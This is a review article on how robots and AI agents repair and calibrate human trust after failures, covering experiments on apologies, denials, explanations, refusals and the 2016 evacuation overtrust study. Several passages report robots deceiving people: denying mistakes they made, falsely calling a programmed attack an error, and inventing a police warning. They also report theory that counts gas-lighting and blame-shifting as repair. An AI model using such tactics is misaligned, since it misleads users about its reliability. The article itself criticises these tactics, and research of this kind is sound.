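# How robots and AI agents repair and calibrate trust by explaining themselves, slowing down and disclosing their limits

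## What trust repair is meant to restore

Trust repair is anything a robot, chatbot or other machine does to restore a person's trust after a mistake, a refusal or a deception. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tested apologies, explanations and promises. They also study people who trust a machine more than they should, and what the machine can do about it.

When a robot helping someone cook drops an egg, the cook has a moment to decide whether to let it pick up the next one. *Believing in BERT* (2016) describes a similar experiment. Participants stood beside a robot called BERT2 in a mock kitchen, with a safety button within reach, and took eggs from three versions of it. After an error, the version that could speak warned them that it would try another way of handing over the egg. At the end, each participant chose one version for the job.

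Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when something is at stake. A person relies on the machine when they accept its action or advice instead of stepping in, and intervenes when they stop it, correct it or take over. Trust and reliance often go together, but a cook with both hands in the dough may let a robot carry on without trusting it.

The dropped egg is a trust violation, an event that lowers trust. Violations tend to affect trust more than successes do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues for a ratio of about 1.5, meaning that a failure lowers trust roughly one and a half times as much as a success raises it.

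After a violation, the cook may trust the robot too little (undertrust) and do all the carrying alone. A cook who has seen only good handovers may trust it too much (overtrust) and look away at the wrong moment. Trust dampening is anything a machine does to lower trust that exceeds its ability, and trust calibration means matching trust to the machine's reliability. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), ergonomics researchers have worked on calibrated trust since the 1980s, at first to help operators of automated equipment perform better.

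de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, name three grounds for trust: the ability to do the task, integrity, and benevolence towards the other members of the team. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, sort trust violations the same way. A robot that drops the egg it is handing to the cook has failed on ability. If it said it would hold on until the cook's hand closed, and then let go early, it has also failed on integrity, because it broke a promise. If it seemed to drop the egg on purpose, the cook would doubt its benevolence.

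Wacquez and colleagues also report an objection from sociology. Betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint people but not betray them, and a sociologist could conclude that people only ever rely on robots. On this view, "I trust you" is something people say to someone who could take advantage of their trust. Wacquez and colleagues look for a middle ground because people do project moral expectations onto robots and react to breaches much as they would with humans. The objection changes little for trust in a robot's ability, since the robot may fail at its task either way. It matters more for integrity and benevolence, because a repair may restore people's belief in intentions the robot doesn't have.

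### Calibration and discrimination

A person can have the right amount of trust overall and still rely on the robot at the wrong moments. Suppose a robot is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two users each rely on it 80 times. The first chooses those 80 cases at random and so accepts, on average, 64 right actions and 16 wrong ones. The second accepts 76 right actions and 4 wrong ones. Both rely on the robot as often as it is right, but the first accepts four times as many wrong actions. The second user is better at discrimination, which means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

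Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put this distinction into mathematics for people who receive advice from an AI system. They define the level of reliance as

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

where a is the final decision, y_AI the AI's recommendation and y_H the answer the person would have given alone. Only cases of disagreement count, because when the two answers agree nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI.

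Their framework then compares four scores. R is the best score an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing case by case between the AI and the human. R₀ is the score from always going with whichever of the two is better on average. B is the score that people actually get. The fourth, R_m, is the best score possible for someone who relies on the AI exactly as often as those people did. With Δ = R − R₀, the shortfall splits into two parts:

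- reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ

We can score the two users by giving one point for each right action they accept, subtracting one for each wrong action they accept, and giving nothing for taking over. A perfect observer who could tell right actions from wrong ones in advance would score R = 80. Letting the robot do everything scores R₀ = 80 − 20 = 60, so Δ is 20. Since both users accept 80 actions, R_m is 80 for each and neither has any reliance loss. The random user scores 64 − 16 = 48, a discrimination loss of (80 − 48)/20 = 1.6. The selective user scores 76 − 4 = 72, a loss of (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4.

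The random user ends up 12 points worse off than someone who never intervenes. Results like this had confused the field. Guo and colleagues point out that when a human with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, the human seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet the errors often come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Neither diagnosis is right for the random user. A message that raised or lowered this person's trust would not fix the problem, but some sign of which handovers are risky might.

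Usage varies, though. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, treats the ability to recognize reliable and unreliable situations as one requirement for effective calibration. Distinguishing that ability from calibration makes it easier to see which of the two an experiment has measured.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers still measure trust most often with questionnaires. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) attributes this to questionnaires being cheap and easy to repeat. That study used a 14-item version of the Trust Perception Scale, which was designed for robots and is suited to repeated use, so researchers can follow trust as it falls and recovers.

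Trust questionnaires measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares two of them. On the Trust Perception Scale, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The other, written for industrial robots, includes items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A robot could score well on one and badly on the other. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) note in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* that researchers have scored one popular 12-item survey sometimes as a single quantity and sometimes as two, trust and distrust.

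A quicker method is a single rating, which researchers can repeat after every task. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used the question "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" with a seven-point scale.

Other measures record what people do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes the judge-advisor set-up, in which a participant receives a recommendation from an AI system and then submits a final answer. Researchers count how often the final answer matches the recommendation (compliance) and how often it is correct. With a physical robot, they can instead count interventions, such as presses of a stop button. If they also log which of the robot's actions were going wrong, they can measure discrimination, or how well people intervene in those actions and leave the others alone.

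*Critical or Compliant?* cites earlier work finding that people's reported trust does not reliably predict how they engage with a system. It therefore also asked participants to flag errors, and analyzed the flags separately from the trust ratings.

A higher trust rating after an apology is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a cook rates their trust in a robot as 6 out of 7 before it drops an egg, 3 afterwards, and 5 once it has apologized. Whether 5 is an improvement on 3 depends on how often the robot drops eggs. If it drops one in a hundred, the apology has corrected an overreaction, but if it drops one in three, the same rating may mean the apology has led the cook to overtrust the robot.

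Cameron and colleagues asked 326 people to judge a guide robot that made an error. People considered the robot more capable when it named its mistake and said how it would fix it than when it only apologized. The plain apology made the robot more likeable and was the only response that raised people's intention to use it. These findings are useful evidence about impressions, but they don't show whether the people who now intended to use the robot were right to.

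Some experiments give participants little evidence for calibrating their trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people waited for a robot to recommend an answer to each test item before giving their own, then filled in a trust questionnaire. They received no feedback on their own performance or the robot's, so they could base their ratings only on their own sense of which answers were right and on how the robot had behaved.

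Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and question calibration as a general goal. Judging whether trust matches trustworthiness requires knowing which outputs were correct. In their example, a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm coming follows an AI system's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there, slips and is hurt. The advice was trustworthy, but it answered only one of the hiker's questions, and perhaps the hiker should have waited or turned back. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. A handover is such a problem, so their criticism has little force there. It is stronger against studies of chatbots that advise on legal or personal decisions, where often nobody can say afterwards what the right answer was.

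### The 2016 evacuation experiment

In the standard example of overtrust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot to safety after watching it do its job badly.

Each participant followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room while a hidden researcher steered it. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the experimenters, reports that the robot took 13 people there efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Participants, who had not been told to expect an emergency, then filled in a survey and read a magazine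 article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. There were exit signs over the way they had come in.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake. The experimenters had expected those 13 to ignore it, so they tested worse robots on a few more people.

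| What participants saw | People | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 |
| Circuitous guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 |
| A breakdown beforehand | 5 | 5 |
| An immobilized robot | 5 | 4 |
| A robot pointing to a dark room | 6 | 2 |

The figures for the breakdown and the dark room come from Computerworld. Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Subtracting the figures for the other conditions from these totals gives the 4 in the immobilized condition.

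I would not read "everyone followed" too literally. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people began the main experiment, but two never left the room and the researchers excluded two more. Thirteen people is also a small group. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, a group of 13 would still contain no refusals about one time in twenty.

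People also may not have felt in danger. Wagner's slides report low scores for realism, and few participants noticed the exit sign. The experimenters suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* in The Christian Science Monitor lists more ordinary explanations they also considered: participants may have guessed that there was no fire, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the study. In the main conditions the robot was pointing at a real exit, so following it was not obviously a mistake. The dark room is a better test of overtrust, and only two of the six people tested there left the way they had come in.

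Later simulations gave a less extreme picture. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) summarizes an online experiment in which a robot offered to lead people all the way out. Of those who had seen no mistake, 75% followed. This fell to 60% after an earlier mistake, to 45% when a crowd ran the other way, and to below 12% with both. Participants therefore took the robot's record into account, though not very strongly. It remains unclear whether simulations or physical experiments are closer to a real fire. Wagner reports mixed results from attempts to confirm simulations with physical robots, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that a convincing sham emergency is difficult to stage when people know they are in an experiment.

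A second field test had a similar result to the one in the smoke-filled hallway. Wagner's slides summarize a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% let it in. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in. A questionnaire alone might well have recorded their suspicion but not that they had opened the door.

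### Repair and dampening as one task

De Visser and colleagues argue that trust repair and trust dampening share one aim, which is to shrink the gap between how trustworthy a robot seems and how trustworthy it is. Repair raises trust that is too low, as with the cook who will not let the robot near another egg, while dampening lowers trust that is too high, as with the evacuee who follows the robot towards a dark room. The pairing comes from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, which identified strategies for both situations.

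Their theory has two loops. In the first, which they call passive calibration, a person predicts how the robot will perform, decides how far to depend on it, watches what happens and adjusts. In the second, active loop, the robot estimates what the person believes about it and compares this with an estimate of its own ability. If the two differ, the robot acts to reduce the difference, for example by explaining or apologizing.

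When should it act? De Visser and colleagues borrow a scheme from signal detection theory, which sorts predictions by whether the predicted event occurred. Applied to the cook, it gives four cases:

- Hit: the robot warns that a wet egg may slip, and it slips. The warning has already lowered expectations, and the robot can refer back to it.
- Miss: the robot gives no warning and drops the egg. Repair matters most here, and de Visser and colleagues think this may be the most frequent case.
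- False alarm: the robot warns and the egg arrives safely. The cook may watch more closely, which does no harm, but repeated needless warnings can wear trust down.
- Correct rejection: no warning and no accident, so nothing needs doing.

Some researchers use "trust violation" more broadly than most, to include a robot that performs unusually well by luck. After a lucky catch, the robot should dampen the cook's trust, because the cook may expect another.

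De Visser and colleagues call the running balance of good and bad acts between two partners "relationship equity". A robot that has built up goodwill can drop an egg without much consequence, but the same mistake after a bad week may end the partnership. This long-term part of the theory implies that the same repair could work well in one team and fail in another with a different history.

One problem with the theory is that its definition of trust repair doesn't require the resulting trust to be accurate. De Visser and colleagues define repair as behavior aimed at increasing trustworthiness and making the other party more open to depending on the robot. Their list of repair methods includes playing down the error, blaming someone else, and "gas-lighting", which they describe as stating that no error occurred. These methods, if they work, do so by misleading people. The theory handles this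 by assuming that the partners are sincere and benevolent, which is a lot to assume of a commercial product. It also requires the robot to judge its own ability well. A robot that overrates itself would reassure the cook when it should be giving a warning.

De Visser and colleagues proposed the theory without an experiment. They deliberately left open how to measure trust and stated that the model was not ready to run on a computer. A later version, by de Visser, Shaw and Tossell (2023), redefines trust as a continuous process of "setting and updating a discrete interaction policy towards another agent". This brings trust closer to reliance, which researchers can observe. Relationship equity is harder to observe. The 2020 theory concerns teams that work together for months or years, whereas the evacuation experiment ended within minutes of the robot's mistake.

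## Apologies, promises and explanations after a robot fails

Most experiments on trust repair test something the robot says. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), sort these statements into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. A kitchen robot that drops an egg could use any of the four.

| Statement | Example | What it asks the cook to believe |
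|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I dropped the egg." | The robot caused the failure and regrets it. |
| Denial | "I didn't drop it. Something knocked my arm." | Something else caused the failure, so the drop is no evidence against the robot. |
| Explanation | "The shell was wet and my grip slipped." | One particular thing caused the failure, whether or not the robot was to blame. |
| Promise | "I'll hold the next one properly." | Whatever the cause was, the robot can and will remove it. |

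Some rough arithmetic shows how differently an apology, a denial, an explanation and a promise should affect the cook. Suppose the robot has handed over nine dry eggs safely and dropped one wet one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, which gives 10/12, or 83%. An apology is no reason to change that figure. If the denial is true, the drop doesn't count, and the estimate rises to 10/11, or 91%. If the explanation is true, the cook should expect 91% with dry eggs but only 1/3 with wet ones. If the promise is true, the old record is out of date, but the cook can't check the promise until the next egg.

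Of the four examples, only the explanation lets the cook know when to step in, so it could improve discrimination as well as the overall level of trust. "My grip slipped" would not do this if the robot didn't mention the wet shell, so a vague explanation may be worth no more than an apology. A false denial raises trust as much as a true one if the cook believes it.

The evidence that any of these statements works is mixed. In the 22 studies Esterwood and Robert found, apologies repaired trust in three, failed to in two and damaged it in one. Denials and promises each succeeded in one study and failed in one. Explanations did worst, succeeding in one study and failing in five. Seven of the studies combined several strategies, so it is hard to tell what each contributed.

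A later meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, described in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), pooled 22 studies that compared trust repair with no repair, with 3,763 participants in total. Repair had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

Explanations had the worst record in the first review and one of the best in the second, partly because the first tallied the results of individual studies and the second pooled them. A small study will usually miss a small effect, so five null results are compatible with a slight benefit, which pooling can detect. The pooled figure still measures only how much trust rose, not whether the robot deserved that trust.

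### Failures of ability and failures of integrity

An average over all failures may also hide differences between them. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, give a psychological reason to expect such differences. People give more weight to good evidence than bad when they judge ability, but do the reverse when they judge integrity. A mathematician who has solved a hard problem can make a slip in addition without looking incompetent, but a student who cheats once looks dishonest despite many honest exams. Listeners will therefore largely discount the fault admitted in an apology for an ability failure. An apology for an integrity failure confirms the most damaging thing they could learn, while a denial leaves some doubt.

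A 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues supported this among humans. Participants played hiring managers and watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, but the reverse was true when it was deliberate misfiling.

Sebo and colleagues tried this with 82 people. Each participant played ten rounds of a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo, shooting asteroids for points. Before round 3, Echo promised not to use a weapon that froze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway. With half the participants, Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like a failure of ability. With the others, Echo celebrated, so the broken promise looked like a failure of integrity.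 After the round, Echo either apologized or denied having pressed the button.

In round 4, participants could use the same weapon on Echo.

| What Echo did after breaking its promise | Participants who froze Echo in round 4 |
|---|---|
| Blamed the wrong button, then apologized | 14% |
| Blamed the wrong button, then denied it | 29% |
| Celebrated, then apologized | 30% |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 60% |

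Participants earned fewer points by retaliating, about 58 on average with the freezing weapon compared with about 90 with the alternative power-up. The urge to punish also faded, and at the two later opportunities participants who had seen Echo celebrate were no more likely than the others to freeze it.

The questionnaire after the game gave somewhat different results. Echo scored 3.54 out of 7 for trust when it said it had pressed the wrong button and apologized, and 2.73 when it gave the same explanation and then denied everything. This matches the accountant experiment, but the results for integrity failures match it poorly. Denial scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than apology on the questionnaire, while twice as many people retaliated after a denial. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people retaliated as an immediate reaction but gave more considered answers on the questionnaire.

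All four versions of Echo broke the same promise and played the same way afterwards, so the differences in trust came only from what they said. The most trusted version called its attack a mistake, although the experimenters had programmed it. Sebo and colleagues warn against using their results to make robots disguise the reason for a failure, since this misleads people about what the robot will do next. They also note that in the accountant experiment a denial backfired once participants learned it was a lie.

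*Lying About Lying* (2023), by Rogers, Webber and Howard, tested deliberate deception by a robot in a driving simulation, with 341 people online and 20 in person. Participants had to rush a friend to hospital. A robot assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit, but there were no police. When asked about this at the end, the robot gave one of several replies, including a bare "I am sorry", apologies that admitted the deception, and one that explained that the robot had feared reckless driving.

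No reply fully restored trust. The bare apology, which did not admit the lie, worked best, probably because it let people keep assuming that the false warning was a malfunction. Among the apologies that did admit the lie, the one that gave a reason worked best.

Even an honest explanation may repair less trust after a deliberate choice than after an error. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error repaired people's views of their partner's ability, integrity and benevolence, while explaining a choice repaired only their view of its ability. The experimenters found no difference between human and robot partners. Perhaps explaining a choice repairs less because it confirms that the partner meant to do what it did, whereas explaining an error gives people grounds to excuse it.

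### A robot that refuses to help

A robot may choose to refuse a request, and that may be the right choice. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in *When Robots Say No*, using a 20-minute computer game in which 38 people searched a burning building alongside a robot. Players could put out some fires alone and needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called it to a fire that needed them both. Half the players received the message "I'm busy." The rest learned that the robot could not come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate.

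In both versions the robot was helping a bystander the player didn't know about. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. Players answered a pop-up question nine times, rating their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

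The explanation did little to limit the initial loss of trust, which was more than three points in both groups. By the end, players who had received the explanation had regained 98% of the trust they lost, while the others had regained about half. The difference between the final scores was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

Webb and colleagues suggest that the explanation took several minutes to work because players reacted emotionally to the rejection and thought about the reason later. Another possibility is that the explanation contained a prediction, which players had to see come true. "Right now" and "first" implied that the robot would return once the evacuation was over, and it did. Players who read "I'm busy" also saw the robot return, but they had been given no explanation that its return could confirm. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

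These results call for caution because each group had only 19 people and the two messages differed in more than whether they gave an explanation. The longer one was also more polite and revealed that the robot was rescuing somebody. Players may have approved of the motive, in which case a robot that explained it was recharging would have gained much less. A third group given a dull but honest reason would have helped to settle this.

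The longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, provides weaker support. Scores out of 100 fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the explanation group. Webb and colleagues count this in favor of explaining because only the first fall was significant (p = 0.047 versus p = 0.090). But the falls differ by about half a point, and finding a significant fall in only one group does not show that the groups differ. Webb and colleagues also compared each group's scores before and after with a test meant for two separate sets of people, which makes both p-values less reliable. The groups did diverge on individual items, with ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rising in the explanation group and falling in the "I'm busy" group.

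This experiment comes closer than most to showing that trust became more accurate. The explanation was true, and a player who could have seen the whole building would presumably have forgiven the robot. But players couldn't check the explanation, so it might have worked just as well if the robot had given it falsely while stuck in a corridor. The game also forced players to use the robot for shared fires, so we can't tell whether anyone would have chosen to depend on it.

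### Repairing at the failure or at the next decision

Webb and colleagues sent their message at the moment of refusal, and cite earlier work on timing in support. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), the best-known experiment on timing, suggests waiting. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, who also ran the smoke-filled hallway experiment, had a robot guide 319 people badly in a virtual office. In a later emergency, the participants had to decide whether to follow it. Apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust the robot could all win people back if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it, but failed if it gave them straight after the mistake.

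Later summaries have reversed the experiment's result. Esterwood and Robert's review cites it as evidence that apologies and promises work better close to the failure, and Webb and colleagues interpret it the same way. A designer who relied on those summaries would have a robot apologize at the wrong time, at least in evacuations.

When a message comes at the moment of decision, people have it fresh in mind and can connect it to what they are about to do, but they are also least able to check it. In an evacuation, someone who hears "I'm sorry about earlier, but I know the way out" has seconds to judge whether that is true. The 2015 experiment measured trust repair by how many people followed the robot, whether or not following was wise.

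There may be no single best moment for a robot to explain a failure. An explanation such as "the shell was wet" is most useful before the robot handles another wet egg, and the robot could well give it twice.

### Repeated failures

A robot that makes one mistake will probably make others. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023, *Robot*). After each one, the robot tried to repair trust with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of the four had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Robert summarized the lesson as "three strikes and you're out", and worried that people would work around such robots and lose their benefits.

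Another reading is that the participants were right not to regain full trust, since three mistakes are good evidence that a robot is less reliable than it first seemed. Full recovery would have meant overtrust unless the robot had improved. This fits Esterwood's own advice to make sure a robot has mastered a new task before it tries to win back trust. Webb and colleagues add that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

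In an experiment by Nesset and colleagues, summarized in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing after its first failure. The paper also cites an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. A promise may therefore work better than an explanation at first but do more harm than silence if the robot fails again, which is a reason to make it only once the fault is fixed. The extra loss of trust is reasonable, because a broken promise suggests that the robot misjudges its own ability or doesn't mean what it says.

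Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether varied failures do more harm than the same failure repeated. They had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. The robot could freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or close its gripper on nothing and carry on as if it held a piece. Eighteen participants saw one of these failures three times, and the other 36 saw all three.

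Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. After that, neither the number of failures (p = 0.72) nor their variety (p = 0.36) had a significant effect on trust, so the analysis doesn't support the abstract's claim that repeating the same failure did less damage. Variety lowered ratings of the robot's intelligence after the second failure, but not after the third. With only six people assigned to each repeated failure, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

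Trust also held steadier here than the "three strikes" lesson would suggest. The puzzles without failures may have helped, since participants saw the robot work properly before each new failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions while its error rate stayed constant. People may have learned to anticipate its errors, which would justify more trust because they could step in at the right times. But they may have merely got used to the errors, which would not justify more trust, and we can't tell which happened from trust ratings alone.

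### Admitting the failure and putting it right

Before a robot can apologize or explain, it has to notice that something went wrong. Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied how much the robot noticed. Each participant met a robot that carried on as if nothing had happened, one that said something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, and one that named its mistake and apologized. The third robot also corrected the error after a failed grasp or a misplaced piece.

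For those two failures, both kinds of admission led to clearly more trust than silence did. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague admission and the full one. After the 15-second freeze, admitting the failure made no reliable difference to trust. Some participants took the freeze for processing time, and admitting a fault that nobody has noticed may not increase trust.

Some of the extra trust seems deserved. Silence left people confused, and one described being "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". A robot that admits its errors tells its partner when to step in, so it is safer to work with than a silent robot that makes as many errors. But the researchers measured trust by asking how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, and saying that something might have gone wrong doesn't make a robot any better at placing puzzle pieces. The experiment would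 have been more informative if they had also reported how often people spotted and corrected errors under each kind of admission.

Participants disagreed about the request for help. Some liked solving the problem together, and others thought the robot was handing them its own job. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite earlier work by Lane and colleagues, in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing.

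A robot may not need to say anything after it fails. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Together, the bet and the rating gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how far the average score moved after the first video.

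| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A video with no failure raised the score by 1.31, and a video in which the robot failed and then recovered had a statistically indistinguishable effect. After participants watched two more successes, 95% of them bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. A small gap remained between people who had first seen an outright failure (3.88) and everyone else (4.58).

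The differences among the five failures are less certain. After correction for multiple tests, they fell just short of the researchers' significance threshold (q = 0.068, against 0.05). If the differences are real, participants seem to have misjudged the robot by giving it credit for smooth movement, even though all five failures left the bottle on the table. When the robot threw away a thermos instead, 42% thought it had succeeded. This failure showed that the robot could grip and release an object, but also that it might not know which object to pick up, which could be the more serious fault in a household robot.

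Betting real money is closer to relying on a robot than answering a questionnaire is. But the bets can't show whether people ended up trusting the robot too much, because the researchers followed every first video with two successes, so anyone who kept betting on the robot won. If some robots had kept failing, the study would have shown whether participants could tell which ones were worth trusting again.

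A robot that can't undo a failure can offer compensation. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation and silence in an online task with a robot that repeatedly failed, sometimes morally and sometimes in its performance. Compensation worked best, raising trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort. Moral failures damaged people's moral trust in the robot and their willingness to continue more than performance failures did.

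Compensation differs from the four statements because it can change what people stand to lose. A cook who knows that the robot will replace any broken egg can sensibly let it carry more eggs, even if it drops them as often as before. The cook depends on the robot more but need not think it more reliable. This makes compensation a relatively honest repair for small losses, though it is little use when the failure injures someone.

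### Faces, voices and human-like robots

Several researchers have tried to make apologies more convincing by changing how the robot looks or sounds. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and a speaker. It fetched foam blocks for a wall in one task and counted bricks in the other. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face, then failed and showed a sad face while it apologized and asked for a second chance.

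In the delivery task, average trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, so participants regained 44% of what they had lost. In the counting task they regained 38%. But no group went without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, as people got over the failure or answered the same questions again.

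The recovery was also uneven. In the delivery task, ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. This is roughly how an apology should affect ratings, since it shows good manners but gives no evidence of skill. Still, the rise in competence ratings had no basis in performance, because the robot did nothing but apologize between the two questionnaires.

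Participants became stricter when deciding whether to give the robot another task. After the first failure and apology, 90% would have given it a similar job, but only 63% would have after the second. Some who refused said two errors in two simple tasks made the robot too unreliable for construction work. Those who were still willing mentioned the apology and the robot's admission of its mistake. So the apology influenced some people's stated willingness to rely on the robot, though nobody had to act on it.

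Participants reacted differently to the sad face. The researchers also compared the five people with the most positive attitudes to robots with the five with the most negative. The apology helped neither group much. Some of the optimists found human speech odd in a robot with a dog-like face. Several pessimists said that on a noisy building site they would rather see the robot act than hear it apologize. Groups of five are too small to establish a pattern, but the pessimists' complaint is fair.

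In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people playing a game trusted a robot with a state-of-the-art synthetic voice more than one with its default voice, but they indicated the opposite in questionnaires. With only the questionnaires, the researchers would have recommended the wrong voice for winning trust. The study also found that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all worked as repairs. Denial's success is a problem for calibration, because the robot had made the mistake it denied.

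Esterwood and Robert tested each of four repair strategies at two levels of human-likeness in an experiment with 164 people, and looked separately at ability, integrity and benevolence. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, Robert concludes that some strategies work better than others and that this can depend on how human the robot appears. If so, a designer could make an apology more effective by giving the robot a more human face, even though the robot would fail just as often.

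The same worry arises when robots adapt their apologies to different people. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people who were generally inclined to trust responded better to apologies. Denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whatever the kind of failure. The researchers suggest that robots should assess people's inclination to trust to keep them collaborating. But trusting people are already more likely to rely on a faulty robot, so a robot that apologized only to the most receptive people would raise trust where the danger of overtrust is greatest.

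## Explanations given with ordinary advice

A robot can also explain a recommendation before anyone knows whether it is right. Suppose a kitchen robot tells the cook to take a cake out of the oven and adds that a probe in the middle reads 97°C. Explanations like this are supposed to help people catch bad advice. The argument for them has four premises:

1. The explanation reveals how the robot reached its recommendation. The robot really did go by the probe.
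2. The person can check the explanation. The cook can push in a skewer.
3. The person does check it.
4. A person who finds a fault stops relying on the recommendation. If the skewer comes out wet, the cake stays in.

If all four are true, people rely on the robot less when it is wrong and as much as before when it is right, which would be better discrimination between good and bad advice.

Even when each premise is mostly true, explanations can still catch few errors, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose 80% of wrong recommendations come with an explanation that reveals the error. The cook is able to recognize the error in 70% of those cases, checks the explanation half the time, and acts on nine in ten of the errors they find. The cook then rejects only about a quarter of the wrong recommendations (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25), and the explanations may make them more comfortable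 with the rest.

### Robots that report their confidence or their sensor readings

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations in an online game with 160 people. Each participant worked with a simulated robot to search a foreign town in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building for gunmen and chemical weapons and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

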